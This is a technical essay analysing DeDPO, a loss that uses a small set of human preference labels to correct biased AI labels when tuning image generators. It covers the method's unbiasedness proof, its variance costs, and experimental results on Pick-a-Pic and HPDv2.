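The loss comes from Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*. In self-training, a teacher model labels the data people have not labelled, and a new model learns from both sets of labels. Zhu and colleagues showed that treating the two sets alike fails even at estimating a simple average. If the teacher's labels far outnumber the true ones, the estimate is close to the teacher's average, and no amount of extra data removes the error. They fix this by changing one coefficient in the loss.

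On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, one network's accuracy was 5.5 points higher with the new loss than with the usual mixture when a fifth of the true labels were used. In finding objects in driving scenes, the new loss scored higher than the mixture with a sixteenth of the true labels (12.3 against 11.6 in average precision) but lower with a quarter of them (27.5 against 28.4).

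*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the same month as DeDPO and applies nearly the same correction to DPO for text. It traces the principle to survey sampling in the 1970s.

### The loss

Suppose $n$ pairs have both a human label $z$ and an AI label $\hat z$, and $N$ more pairs have only an AI label. With $\ell(a,\cdot)$ as the cross-entropy loss from Diffusion-DPO, the DeDPO loss is

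$$L_{\text{DeDPO}}=\frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{\text{all pairs}}\ell(a,\hat z)\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}}\big[\ell(a,z)-\ell(a,\hat z)\big]$$

The left-hand sum is ordinary training on AI labels. The right-hand sum estimates how far that loss is from the loss human labels would give. Each human-labelled pair also needs an AI label, but the generator computes its logit only once, so the correction adds very little computation. The doubly robust method of Xu and colleagues for language models has a similar structure but generates new outputs during training, whereas DeDPO uses a fixed dataset.

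The correction is unbiased, meaning that the expected value of the corrected loss is the human-label loss. To prove this, fix the generator's parameters, and let $A$ and $H$ be its average AI-label loss and average human-label loss over the population of pairs.

1. The left-hand sum averages the AI-label loss over a sample from this population, so its expected value is $A$.
2. The human-labelled pairs are a random sample from the same population, so the expected value of the right-hand sum is $H-A$.
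3. The total is $A+(H-A)=H$.

The proof does not depend on the accuracy of the AI labels, but it requires the parameters to be fixed before sampling. Once the generator has trained on the sampled pairs, it has partly fitted their chance features, so the loss is no longer an unbiased measure of how well it would do on other pairs. Ordinary DPO has the same limitation.

### One target for each pair

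Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, all three terms merge into one with a new target. A pair without a human label keeps the target $\hat z$. A human-labelled pair gets

$$\hat z+\frac{n+N}{n}\,(z-\hat z)$$

In their main experiments, Pham and colleagues use 1,250 human-labelled pairs and 3,750 pairs with AI labels only, so the factor is 5,000 / 1,250 = 4:

| AI label | Human label | Target |
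|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 |
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 |

If the AI label on a human-checked pair is correct, it stays the same. If it is wrong, it becomes 4 when the human label is 1, or −3 when the human label is 0. The correction overshoots the human label by three to compensate for similar pairs that nobody checked.

In an example with four pairs, each containing a photograph and an illustration, people prefer the photograph every time, the AI labeller chose the illustration every time, and a person has checked one pair. At the start of training, the three unchecked pairs each pull towards the illustration with strength 0.5, and the checked pair pulls towards the photograph with strength 3.5. The net pull towards the photograph is 2.0, the same as four correct labels would give. The two remain equal as the generator learns. When the implied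 probability of the photograph reaches 0.88, the unchecked pairs pull towards the illustration with a combined strength of 3 × 0.88 = 2.64, and the checked pair pulls towards the photograph with strength 3.12. The net pull is 0.48, which matches four correct labels at 0.12 each.

The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example, in which the labeller made all its errors on 170 photo-illustration pairs and robust DPO did more harm than no correction. If people check exactly a quarter of these pairs and a quarter of the other 830, DeDPO gives both groups the correct average target of 1, even if nobody knows that the errors are all in the photo-illustration pairs.

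However, a random draw will rarely include exactly a quarter of a group. About two times in three, people would check between 37 and 48 of the 170 pairs, which puts the average target between 0.87 and 1.13. The correction is less reliable for rarer kinds of error. If the labeller mislabels a group of only eight pairs, there is a 10% chance that nobody checks any of them, and all eight keep their wrong labels. Pham and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that the correction may be less effective when errors are specific to individual pairs.

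The cancellation also depends on the generator treating similar pairs alike. Pham and colleagues expect correcting one pair to change how the generator treats similar ones, which is plausible for a broad preference such as photographs over illustrations. But if the network memorises the checked pair separately, the correction does not help with the other three. With a target of 4, the pull on that pair also never drops below 3, and its loss falls without limit as its logit grows. Robust DPO has a milder form of the same weakness.

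Out-of-range targets may explain why training could become unstable when Zhu and colleagues minimised their loss directly. They therefore started with the teacher's labels alone and steadily increased the weight of the correction until the last pass through the data. For the driving scenes, they left the correction out until the last pass.

### Balanced batches and a weight of 2

Pham and colleagues reduce the large factor differently, by filling half of every training batch with human-labelled pairs, whatever the sizes of the two sets. The factor is the inverse of the human-labelled share of the batch, so it becomes 2, and a checked pair with a wrong AI label gets a target of 2 or −1. With 1,250 human-labelled pairs and 3,750 others, each human-labelled pair appears three times as often as each of the others, with a new timestep and new Gaussian noise every time. In the example of the always-wrong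 labeller, the human-labelled half of the batch has target 2 and the other half has target 0, so the average is still 1.

Pham and colleagues explain that balanced batches put the human correction into every update and leave the expected loss unchanged. There is another effect, which becomes visible when the loss is written in a form given by Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, a paper on language models:

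$$\text{human-label loss}+\lambda\,\big(\text{AI-label loss on unchecked pairs}-\text{AI-label loss on checked pairs}\big)$$

Each loss is an average over its own set of pairs. The bracket has an expected value of zero, so every $\lambda$ gives an unbiased loss. Setting $\lambda=0$ means training on human labels alone. The DeDPO formula corresponds to $\lambda=N/(n+N)$, which is 0.75 in the main experiments. Balanced batches correspond to $\lambda=0.5$, so they rely less on the AI labels than the formula does, which is an advantage.

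### What the convergence theorem promises

Unbiasedness concerns the loss for a fixed generator. Pham and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared distance between the trained generator's logits and the best possible ones. The bound has two terms. The first is the statistical error from having a finite number of pairs. The second is the error in the AI labels multiplied by the error in the estimated chance that a pair received a human label.

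In the first version of the paper, Pham and colleagues assume that the error in the chances is no larger than the error in the AI labels. The product then shrinks with the fourth power of the AI labeller's error, which they call the theorem's most exciting aspect. The revised version treats this result as a special case. The fourth power hardly matters for DeDPO as they use it, because a developer who draws pairs at random knows the chances exactly, so the product is zero however bad the labeller is.

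The statistical term shrinks as the total number of pairs grows, but its constant depends on the inverse of the human-labelled share, so adding only AI labels makes the constant larger. The shrinkage is therefore not evidence that an AI label is worth as much as a human one. Zhu and colleagues state that the error in their version shrinks with the total number of labels if the AI labels are perfect, and otherwise with the number of true labels.

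The theorem also assumes that the logits stay within fixed limits and that the generator belongs to a class of functions of limited complexity. Its bound is far too loose to predict results for a network with hundreds of millions of parameters and 5,000 training pairs. It is more useful for explaining why the labeller's errors need not carry over to the generator.

### Why self-training breaks it

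The theorem also requires that the AI labeller learned from data independent of the pairs used to train the generator. An outside vision-language model such as Qwen2.5-VL can meet this condition. Pham and colleagues also consider self-training, which fails the condition because the generator labels the unchecked pairs itself, using the sign or size of its own logit from an earlier stage of training.

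Suppose the generator has memorised the 1,250 human labels and then labels all 5,000 pairs. It reproduces the human labels on the checked pairs, so $z-\hat z$ is zero for each of them and the correction is zero too. These pairs are no longer a fair sample of its mistakes, because it was trained on their labels. If it mislabels a fifth of the remaining 3,750 pairs, all 750 wrong labels go into training uncorrected.

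The standard remedy is to split the human labels, train the labeller on one half and compute the correction from the other. Zhu and colleagues note that this preserves their guarantee up to a constant factor. With 1,250 human labels, however, each half has only 625. Pham and colleagues report that splitting made both the labeller and the generator significantly worse, so they prefer pretrained vision-language models.

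An outside labeller can lose its independence in less obvious ways, such as when a developer rewrites the labelling instructions until the AI model agrees with the 1,250 human labels. The developer has then tuned the model on the pairs meant to reveal its errors. The harm is probably small if the developer tries a few versions of the instructions, and larger if they fine-tune the model on those pairs.

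### Unbiased does not mean helpful

An unbiased correction can still be worse than discarding the AI labels, because it is estimated from a limited number of pairs. Pham and colleagues say it can add variance, and they do not claim it is always harmless in a finite sample.

We can work out the cost ourselves in a simple case. Suppose the aim is only to estimate the average human label. Each image is equally likely to win, the AI labels are all 0 or 1, and the labeller errs equally often in both directions. Let $q$ be the agreement rate and $w=N/(n+N)$ the share of pairs with AI labels only. The DeDPO estimate is

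$$\underbrace{\text{average of }(z-w\hat z)}_{\text{checked pairs}}+\;w\times\underbrace{\text{average of }\hat z}_{\text{unchecked pairs}}$$

Both kinds of label have variance 1/4, and their covariance on the same pair is $(2q-1)/4$. The part from the checked pairs therefore has variance $\big[1+w^2-2w(2q-1)\big]/4n$. The unchecked pairs number $nw/(1-w)$, so their part has variance $w(1-w)/4n$. Human labels alone would give $1/4n$. Adding the two parts and dividing by this gives

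$$\frac{\text{variance with DeDPO}}{\text{variance with human labels alone}}=1+w(3-4q)$$

The break-even point is an agreement rate of 75%, whatever the share of AI labels. Below it, every added AI label makes the estimate worse. The table gives the ratio for $w=0.75$, together with the ratios for balanced batches and for the best possible choice of $\lambda$, which is $w(2q-1)$:

| Agreement rate | DeDPO formula | Balanced batches | Best $\lambda$ |
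|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.75 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 83% | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 93% | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

The 83% and 93% rates are for Qwen2.5-VL on the two filtered datasets, and the 50% rate is for CLIP on the first. At 83%, balanced batches are almost exactly the best choice. They also lower the break-even point to 67%. Pham and colleagues do not present the weight of 2 as a way to reduce variance, so this may be luck.

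The gain is smaller than the number of AI labels suggests. At 83% agreement, under the formula, adding 3,750 AI labels to 1,250 human labels gives as much information as about 1,640 human labels. The AI labels are therefore worth about 400 human ones, or about 600 with balanced batches. On ordinary Pick-a-Pic pairs there may be no gain. A labeller that did no better than the human guessers, at 68%, would give a ratio of 1.21 under the formula and 0.97 with balanced batches.

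This example shows only the noise that the correction adds. The labeller's errors cancel out on average, so naive mixing would also be unbiased here, and less noisy. If the labeller consistently favoured illustrations, the errors would not cancel, and the correction would remove the resulting bias. The noise ratios for averages carry over only approximately to training. At the start of training, every pair's gradient has a weight of one half, so about the same ratios apply to the noise in the gradient, unless the labeller's errors fall mainly on pairs with unusually large gradients. Later, the ratios also depend on the logits.

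A weak predictor causes the same problem outside preference tuning. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which popularised this kind of correction in statistics, includes a test on estimating deforestation. With a deliberately crude prediction model, the corrected method needed 40 true data points to reach a statistically significant result, compared with 35 for the method that used true data alone.

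Tuning $\lambda$ to the labeller largely removes this risk. In the table, the best $\lambda$ for a labeller that guesses at random is zero, which ignores its labels. But the trainer must estimate the best value from the same few human labels, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that this can do more harm than good. For normally distributed data, the tuned correction beats using the $n$ human labels alone only if the correlation between AI and human labels is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. With 1,250 human labels, that threshold is 0.03, which almost any labeller would meet. With 20, it is 0.24, which for labels of 0 and 1 would correspond to an agreement rate of about 62%.

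### Would some bias be better?

Frankel and colleagues prove that, for every unbiased method in the family above, the number of human labels sets a floor on the variance that extra AI labels cannot lower, even with the best $\lambda$. In the example with 83% agreement, an unlimited supply of AI labels would make 1,250 human labels count as at most about 2,200. The floor disappears only if the human and AI labels produce gradients that rise and fall in exact proportion.

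Frankel and colleagues therefore give up unbiasedness. Their method, ABC-Align, can reduce the weight of the human labels below one and shift it to the AI labels. If $B$ is the bias from relying on AI labels alone and $V$ is the lowest variance that an unbiased method can reach, the best weight for the human labels, given plentiful AI labels, is

$$\frac{B^2}{B^2+V}$$

The method gives most of the weight to an AI labeller with little bias and returns to an unbiased correction if the labeller is heavily biased. It adjusts these weights during training. Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier unbiased methods on language models when human labels are few.

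Whether image generators would benefit depends on the size of the bias. In the example of the average label, $\sqrt V$ is about one percentage point with 1,250 human labels and 83% agreement. Accepting the bias would then help noticeably only if the average AI label were within a point or two of the average human label. With 50 human labels, $\sqrt V$ is about five points, so there is more reason to accept some bias. A labeller that always picks the illustration is off by 100 points on photo-illustration pairs, so the unbiased correction is the better choice there.

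ABC-Align applies its rule at each update, where $n$ is only the number of human labels in the batch, so the noise is much larger. Because noise partly cancels over many updates while a consistent bias remains, the rule probably allows more bias than is good for the final model. Frankel and colleagues offer a variant that removes the bias gradually.

### Choosing the pairs for people to label

The proof of unbiasedness fails if the human-labelled pairs are not a random sample, and developers have good reasons to choose them in other ways, such as sending people the pairs on which the AI labeller is least certain. Suppose the labeller is wrong on 40% of the least certain quarter and about 9% of the rest, or 17% overall. If people check only the uncertain quarter, DeDPO corrects all pairs as if the labeller were wrong on 40% of them, and the average target for the better image is 1.23 instead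 of 1. The labeller's confident mistakes, which are the most likely to follow a pattern, receive no correction.

A developer can still concentrate on uncertain pairs by giving every pair some chance of being selected and recording that chance. If each pair in the uncertain quarter has a 70% chance and every other pair has a 10% chance, people check the same number of pairs. The factor in the target becomes the inverse of the pair's chance, which is 1.4 for uncertain pairs and 10 for the rest. The result is unbiased again, but a single disagreement on a confident pair now has a very large effect.

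Reusing an old human dataset such as Pick-a-Pic is risky because an AI labeller may make different mistakes on images from newer generators. Xia and colleagues correct for such mismatches by weighting each human-labelled pair by the ratio of its probability in the AI-labelled source to its probability in the human-labelled source. They estimate the weights with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart. (Zhu and colleagues propose similar weights, but their formula divides by this ratio where it should multiply.) Weighting cannot help if the old generators never produced anything like the new images, because the human dataset then has no similar pairs to weight. Pham and colleagues found little benefit in weights that vary from pair to pair, and recommend drawing the pairs for human labelling from the same pool as the AI-labelled pairs.

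### Human labels worth trusting

DeDPO treats human labels as correct. If people share a taste that the developer doesn't want to reproduce, the correction steers the generator towards it, as plain DPO on human labels would. Random errors in the human labels do no more harm on average than in plain DPO, so if a tenth of those labels are flipped, the average target is 0.9. But each error has a larger effect than in plain DPO, because the correction amplifies every disagreement between the human and AI labels, even when the human is wrong.

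Suppose people mislabel 10% of the 1,250 checked pairs at random, and the AI labeller independently mislabels 17%. People and the labeller then disagree on about 295 pairs. On 191 of these, the AI label is wrong and the correction is in the right direction. On the other 104, the AI label is right, and the human error replaces it with a target of 4 or −3 on the wrong side. More than a third of the corrections therefore make the target worse.

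The PickScore filter that Pham and colleagues apply to their datasets reduces this problem, because people probably make fewer mistakes on the clearer pairs that remain. A developer with a good estimate of the human flip rate could also replace $z$ in the formula with robust DPO's target, which would restore the correct average but make the targets even larger. Having several people judge each checked pair is simpler and also shows where they disagree. It costs more per pair, but few pairs are checked, and each one affects how the generator learns from the thousands of unchecked pairs.

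## How well the correction works, by metrics, AI judges and human raters

Pham and colleagues tested DeDPO on their filtered sets of 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic v2 and HPDv2, with human labels for 1,250 pairs and Qwen2.5-VL's labels for the other 3,750. Because people had already labelled all 5,000 pairs, the team could also train on the full set of human labels and see how close DeDPO came. They then generated images for PartiPrompts, a public collection of about 1,600 test prompts. Each cell gives PickScore and HPSv2 (multiplied by 100), from the first version of the paper:

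| Training | Pick-a-Pic, SD 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | HPDv2, SD 1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on 1,250 winning images | 21.64 / 27.62 | 22.01 / 27.87 | 21.48 / 26.94 | 21.60 / 27.26 |
| DPO, 1,250 human labels only | 21.76 / 27.76 | 22.57 / 28.34 | 21.61 / 27.63 | 22.48 / 28.44 |
| Naive mixing | 21.71 / 27.39 | 22.61 / 28.71 | 21.69 / 27.62 | 22.52 / 28.53 |
| DeDPO | 21.91 / 27.80 | 22.83 / 28.76 | 21.66 / 27.70 | 22.55 / 28.56 |
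| DPO, all 5,000 human labels | 21.88 / 27.79 | 22.84 / 28.76 | 21.61 / 27.60 | 22.53 / 28.45 |

On the Pick-a-Pic pairs, DeDPO matches full human supervision with a quarter of the human labels. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, naive mixing slightly lowers PickScore compared with discarding the AI labels, from 21.76 to 21.71, while DeDPO raises it to 21.91. The differences are less pronounced on HPSv2. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, training with 1,250 human labels scores almost the same as training with 5,000, and on SDXL, naive mixing already achieves 0.37 of the 0.42 points that full supervision adds.

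The HPDv2 pairs are a poor test because quadrupling the number of human labels hardly improves the generator there, which leaves little for a correction to recover. In the first version of the paper, naive mixing beats DeDPO by 0.03 in PickScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the revised version, DeDPO leads in that comparison too.

### Adding more labels

The first version also reports what happens with larger pools of Pick-a-Pic pairs. In one series the number of human labels stays at about 1,250 and only the AI labels increase. In the other, people label a quarter of the pairs at every size. These are PickScores for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

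| Total pairs | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mixing, 1,250 human labels | 21.71 | 21.82 | – | 21.70 | – | 21.69 |
| DeDPO, 1,250 human labels | 21.91 | 21.92 | – | 21.96 | – | 21.89 |
| Naive mixing, a quarter human | 21.71 | 21.76 | 21.79 | – | 21.76 | 21.70 |
| DeDPO, a quarter human | 21.91 | 21.86 | 21.87 | – | 21.85 | 21.87 |

Naive mixing peaks at 21.82 and falls to 21.69 with nearly 99,000 AI labels, whereas DeDPO stays near 21.9 throughout. Pham and colleagues conclude that large quantities of noisy AI labels can harm a generator and that DeDPO is robust to them. DeDPO avoids the decline, but its score doesn't improve when the number of AI labels grows from 3,750 to nearly 99,000. The larger pools probably also contain worse pairs, since the first 5,000 were the best by PickScore's ranking, so the table doesn't separate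 the effect of quantity from that of quality.

Most surprisingly, the last column shows that with 100,000 pairs, the scores are almost the same whether people labelled 1,250 of them or 25,000. DeDPO scores 21.89 and 21.87, and naive mixing 21.69 and 21.70. In a smaller test in the revision, people labelled half the pairs, and DeDPO scored 21.85 and naive mixing 21.70, no better than when people labelled a quarter.

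Balanced batches may explain this, because they give the human labels the same total weight in the loss whether there are 1,250 or 25,000 of them. PickScore seems to depend more on that weight than on the number of different human labels.

### Which differences exceed chance

Pham and colleagues repeated the evaluation with 15 random seeds. The standard deviation of PickScore was about 0.008 for DeDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.009 on SDXL, and slightly larger for the DPO versions. DeDPO's 0.01 deficit against full supervision on SDXL is within this variation. Its leads of 0.02 and 0.03 on SDXL with HPDv2 are one to two times the spread expected between two single runs. Its leads of 0.20 and 0.22 over naive mixing on Pick-a-Pic are far larger than that spread.

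However, the paper calls these "test runs", and the tiny spread suggests that the team drew new images from the same trained generators instead of training new ones. If so, the spread across seeds reflects only chance in drawing the images. It leaves out chance in training, which comes from the choice of the 1,250 pairs, the order of the batches and the Gaussian noise. The revised table also prints identical margins of error for both datasets, so the team may have measured the spread on only one.

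The scaling table allows a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance between training runs. Its eight DeDPO generators score from 21.85 to 21.96, with no clear trend. If chance alone explained these differences, the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.04, and two generators would have to differ by about 0.1 before the gap meant much. This threshold is probably too strict, because the eight generators also had different data. By this standard, DeDPO's leads on Pick-a-Pic over naive mixing and over human labels alone are still real, but every PickScore comparison between the DPO variants on HPDv2 is a tie. DeDPO also ties with full supervision on both generators, which is enough to support its main claim.

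### Unfiltered pairs and a different kind of generator

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL both use a U-Net, an older design for the denoising network. The revision adds PixArt-Sigma, which uses a transformer, the design behind language models, at resolutions of 512 and 1,024 pixels. It also adds a test on 5,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs drawn at random, without the PickScore filter. Each cell gives PickScore and the percentage of prompts on which that generator's image had the highest ImageReward of the four:

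| Training | Unfiltered, SD 1.5 | Unfiltered, PixArt 512 | Filtered, PixArt 512 | Filtered, PixArt 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, human labels only | 21.67 / 19.1% | 22.34 / 19.0% | 22.60 / 19.3% | 22.81 / 20.7% |
| Naive mixing | 21.69 / 23.1% | 22.57 / 22.2% | 22.66 / 20.8% | 22.84 / 24.0% |
| DeDPO | 21.75 / 28.7% | 22.58 / 28.7% | 22.72 / 29.8% | 22.87 / 26.7% |
| DPO, all human labels | 21.75 / 29.1% | 22.67 / 30.1% | 22.75 / 30.2% | 22.89 / 28.6% |

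The four rows rank in nearly the same order in every column, which is good evidence that the correction helps on average. But its PickScore leads over naive mixing are small, from 0.01 to 0.06. In the second column, naive mixing scores 0.23 higher than human labels alone, and the correction adds another 0.01.

The ImageReward percentages separate the methods more clearly. Four equally good generators would each win 25% of prompts. With about 1,600 prompts, DeDPO's lead over naive mixing is three to five standard errors in the first three columns and about one and a half in the last. But this measure counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, so it shows how often DeDPO's images score higher, not by how much. It also depends on which other generators are in the comparison.

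Naive mixing does better in these tests than its reputation suggests, and uncorrected AI labels usually help a little when the labeller is as good as Qwen2.5-VL. Across the eight combinations of dataset and generator in this table and the main one, naive mixing has a lower PickScore than human labels alone only on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the filtered Pick-a-Pic pairs.

### PickScore as both filter and metric

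Pham and colleagues used PickScore both to select the training pairs and to score the results, which could favor some methods over others. In the revision, they point out that PickScore never determines which image of a pair is the winner, that the test prompts and images are new, and that every method trains on the same filtered pairs, so the filter alone can't explain why one method beats another.

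The reply rules out the most direct circularity, in which the same metric supplies the labels and grades the result, as in the majority-vote experiment of Zhang and colleagues. The argument about shared data is less convincing. In the first version, the Pick-a-Pic subset is called "FiFA-5K", after the filter of Yang and colleagues, which favours pairs with a large difference in PickScore. In such pairs, people mostly choose the image with the higher PickScore, so a generator that closely follows the human labels also follows PickScore. The filter would then favour DeDPO over naive mixing, even though both use the same pairs.

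The unfiltered test addresses the objection better and gives it some support. Without the filter, DeDPO's lead over naive mixing in PickScore shrinks from 0.20 to 0.06 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.06 to 0.01 on PixArt-Sigma. Some of this drop could have a different cause, since the human labels on unfiltered pairs are noisier and therefore less useful to any method. The ImageReward lead on PixArt-Sigma shrinks proportionally less, from 9.0 to 6.4 percentage points.

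The choice of metric also affects how much of the benefit of full supervision DeDPO seems to recover. The revision measures this as the share of the gap between naive mixing and full supervision that DeDPO closes, capped at 100%:

| Dataset and generator | By PickScore | By ImageReward wins |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, SD 1.5 | 100% | 39% |
| Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | 96% | 91% |
| HPDv2, SD 1.5 | no gap to close | 90% |
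| HPDv2, SDXL | 100% | 82% |
| Pick-a-Pic, PixArt 512 | 67% | 96% |
| Pick-a-Pic, PixArt 1,024 | 60% | 59% |

ImageReward deserves more weight here because it was not used in the filtering or trained on either dataset. On ImageReward, DeDPO closes most of the gap in five of the six settings. The exception is the setting with the best-known result, where DeDPO seems to surpass full supervision on PickScore.

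### Good labellers, bad labellers and coin flips

The correction should matter most when the labeller is bad. Pham and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL with plain CLIP, which matches the human label on only about half of the Pick-a-Pic pairs, and with self-training, in which the generator labels the pairs itself. These are PickScores from the first version:

| Labeller and method | Pick-a-Pic, SD 1.5 | Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | HPDv2, SD 1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
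|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI labels | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| CLIP, naive mixing | 21.46 | 22.50 | 21.53 | 22.45 |
| CLIP, DeDPO | 21.90 | 22.57 | 21.60 | 22.44 |
| Self-training, naive mixing | 21.79 | 22.60 | 21.60 | 22.50 |
| Self-training, DeDPO | 21.84 | 22.62 | 21.65 | 22.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, naive mixing | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, DeDPO | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.66 | 22.55 |

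In all four columns, mixing in CLIP's labels makes the generator worse than using no AI labels. DeDPO reverses this loss on both generators trained on Pick-a-Pic pairs and on one of the two trained on HPDv2. This protection against poor labels is arguably a better reason to use the method than its tie with full supervision, because a developer may not know in advance how good a labeller is. With self-training the correction adds only 0.02 to 0.05, which is expected if the generator has partly memorised the human labels that should reveal its errors. HPSv2, however, ranks the labellers differently. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, DeDPO scores 27.92 with self-training and 27.80 with Qwen2.5-VL.

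DeDPO's score of 21.90 in the table, with CLIP's labels on Stable Diffusion 1.5, is hard to explain. By the earlier variance calculation, adding labels that are right only half the time should make the estimate slightly noisier than human labels alone, so DeDPO should score at most about 21.76. Instead, it scores slightly above full human supervision. The other three columns match the prediction, with DeDPO scoring 0 to 0.04 below the score without AI labels.

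In the revision, random labels don't help, which suggests that the extra pairs don't help merely for some reason unrelated to their labels, such as keeping the generator from overfitting to 1,250 pairs. When the AI labels were human labels with half of them flipped at random, DeDPO scored 21.65 and naive mixing 21.56, both lower than with human labels alone. CLIP might be right about most pairs of one kind and wrong about most of another, but the gain and the loss would cancel in the variance formula. A lucky training run could explain the excess of 0.14, though it is large even by the rough estimate of training luck above. Training several generators on CLIP's labels would settle whether the excess was luck.

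DeDPO's advantage depends on the kind of label error as well as the number. With about half the labels wrong, it leads naive mixing by 0.44 when the errors come from CLIP and by 0.09 when they are random. This fits the method's purpose of correcting mistakes that similar pairs share. In the revision, DeDPO stays ahead as agreement on the Pick-a-Pic pairs is varied from roughly 50% to 90%.

Random errors sometimes did more harm than systematic ones, though. In the first version, naive mixing scored 21.71 with Qwen2.5-VL's labels and 21.49 when these were replaced by human labels with a random 20% flipped, although the error rates are similar. Qwen2.5-VL probably makes many of its mistakes on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, while random flips also reverse labels on pairs where one image is plainly better.

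### Is it the correction or the weighting?

DeDPO differs from naive mixing in two ways, and the experiments change both at once. According to the code in the revision, naive mixing adds the average loss on human-labelled pairs to the average loss on AI-labelled pairs. With balanced batches, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{naive}}=\ell_{\text{human}}+\ell_{\text{AI, unchecked}}$$

$$L_{\text{DeDPO}}=\ell_{\text{human}}+\tfrac12\,\ell_{\text{AI, unchecked}}-\tfrac12\,\ell_{\text{AI, checked}}$$

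DeDPO therefore doubles the weight of the human labels relative to the AI labels on unchecked pairs, in addition to subtracting the AI-label loss on checked pairs. The doubled weight might improve the generator even without the subtraction. Training with $\ell_{\text{human}}+\tfrac12\,\ell_{\text{AI, unchecked}}$, and preferably with several other weights, would test this, but Pham and colleagues report no such baseline.

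The reported results suggest that weighting the AI labels would not be enough on its own. Naive mixing, which gives the AI labels a weight of 1, scores 21.71 on the Pick-a-Pic pairs for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 22.61 for SDXL. Training on human labels alone, equivalent to a weight of 0, scores 21.76 and 22.57. A weight of one half would have to do much better than both to reach DeDPO's 21.91 and 22.83. This is possible, because a moderate amount of biased but plentiful data can be better than either none or a lot, and naive mixing did reach 21.82 with a larger pool.

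The subtraction also changes which human labels get the extra weight. At the start of training, a human-labelled pair on which the person and the AI labeller agree has the same influence as a pair labelled only by the AI, just as in naive mixing. A pair on which they disagree has three times as much influence, in the direction of the human label. If the labeller agrees with people 83% of the time, the human-labelled pairs have about a third more total influence than in naive mixing, and nearly all of the increase goes to correcting the labeller. Simple reweighting would instead double the influence of every human label. If a generator trained that way matched DeDPO, a developer could skip AI labelling of the human-labelled pairs and avoid out-of-range targets.

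### Robust methods from language models, tried on images

Three teams have tried robust methods from language models on image generators. The table shows how much each method's PickScore differs from that of plain DPO trained on the same labels. IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss, often serves as a robust baseline, though it was not designed for label noise. The α-DPO figures come from an online summary of its paper.

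| Generator and labels | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | Dr. DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, original human labels (Zhang and colleagues) | – | +0.08 | – | +0.04 |
| SDXL, original human labels (Zhang and colleagues) | – | +0.04 | – | – |
| SDXL, 20% of labels flipped at random (Li and colleagues, α-DPO) | −0.13 | −0.10 | – | – |
| SD 1.5, human and Qwen2.5-VL labels (Pham and colleagues) | −0.07 | – | −0.08 | −0.19 |
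| SD 1.5, AI labels replaced by 20% random flips (Pham and colleagues) | +0.13 | – | +0.17 | +0.02 |

No method is reliably better than plain DPO. The last two rows fit the theory, because methods designed for random flips help against random flips and do harm when the errors come from a vision-language model. However, the robust methods' scores hardly change between these two rows (Dr. DPO scores 21.63 and 21.66). Most of the change comes from plain DPO, which does much worse with random flips. The third row contradicts the theory, as do the ImageReward scores from the same experiment. The generators and training settings differ, and most of these gaps are small enough for random variation between training runs to matter.

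The absolute scores are more useful to a developer who has both human and AI labels. With Qwen2.5-VL's labels, conservative DPO, Dr. DPO and IPO score between 21.52 and 21.64, while training on the 1,250 human labels alone scores 21.76. Discarding the AI labels would therefore have given a better score than using any of these three methods.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other three methods, because they don't use information about which labels are human, while DeDPO depends on it. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that these methods assume a different setting. A fairer test would apply robust DPO's corrected targets only to the AI labels, with a flip rate estimated from the 1,250 checked pairs. The paper's first version does not include this test.

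The revision adds a stronger competitor, the doubly robust method of Xu and colleagues, which, like DeDPO, uses human labels to correct an AI model's judgments. It scores 21.85 against DeDPO's 21.91, a gap that could easily be due to chance variation in training. It also beats human labels alone by 0.09, which none of the other language-model methods does. This suggests that checking the AI's judgments against human labels matters more than the exact formula for doing so.

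### The AI judge and the human raters disagree

For the first version, Pham and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare images from SDXL generators on 200 PartiPrompts. The model saw the two images in random order and chose a winner or a tie for general preference, visual appeal and prompt alignment. The revision reports a study with human raters. The table sets both beside the win rate that PickScore's formula implies for the average scores on SDXL:

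| Comparison | Implied by PickScore | AI judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeDPO against full human supervision | about 50% for DeDPO | about 57% for DeDPO, 27–31% for full supervision | 54.0% for full supervision (general preference) |
| DeDPO against naive mixing | about 55% for DeDPO | 76–78% for DeDPO | 54–57% for DeDPO |

The AI judge's figures are for general preference and visual appeal. On prompt alignment, the judge rated DeDPO and full supervision about equal, with many ties.

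The AI judge rates a generator trained on a quarter of the human labels clearly better than one trained on all of them, while the human raters lean slightly the other way. The two studies have different set-ups, so comparing them is not a clean test of the judge. But their results on naive mixing differ by about 20 percentage points, and the standard error of a percentage based on 200 prompts is only about three points. The human result against full supervision is much closer to an even split, and with only a few hundred votes it would be indistinguishable from one.

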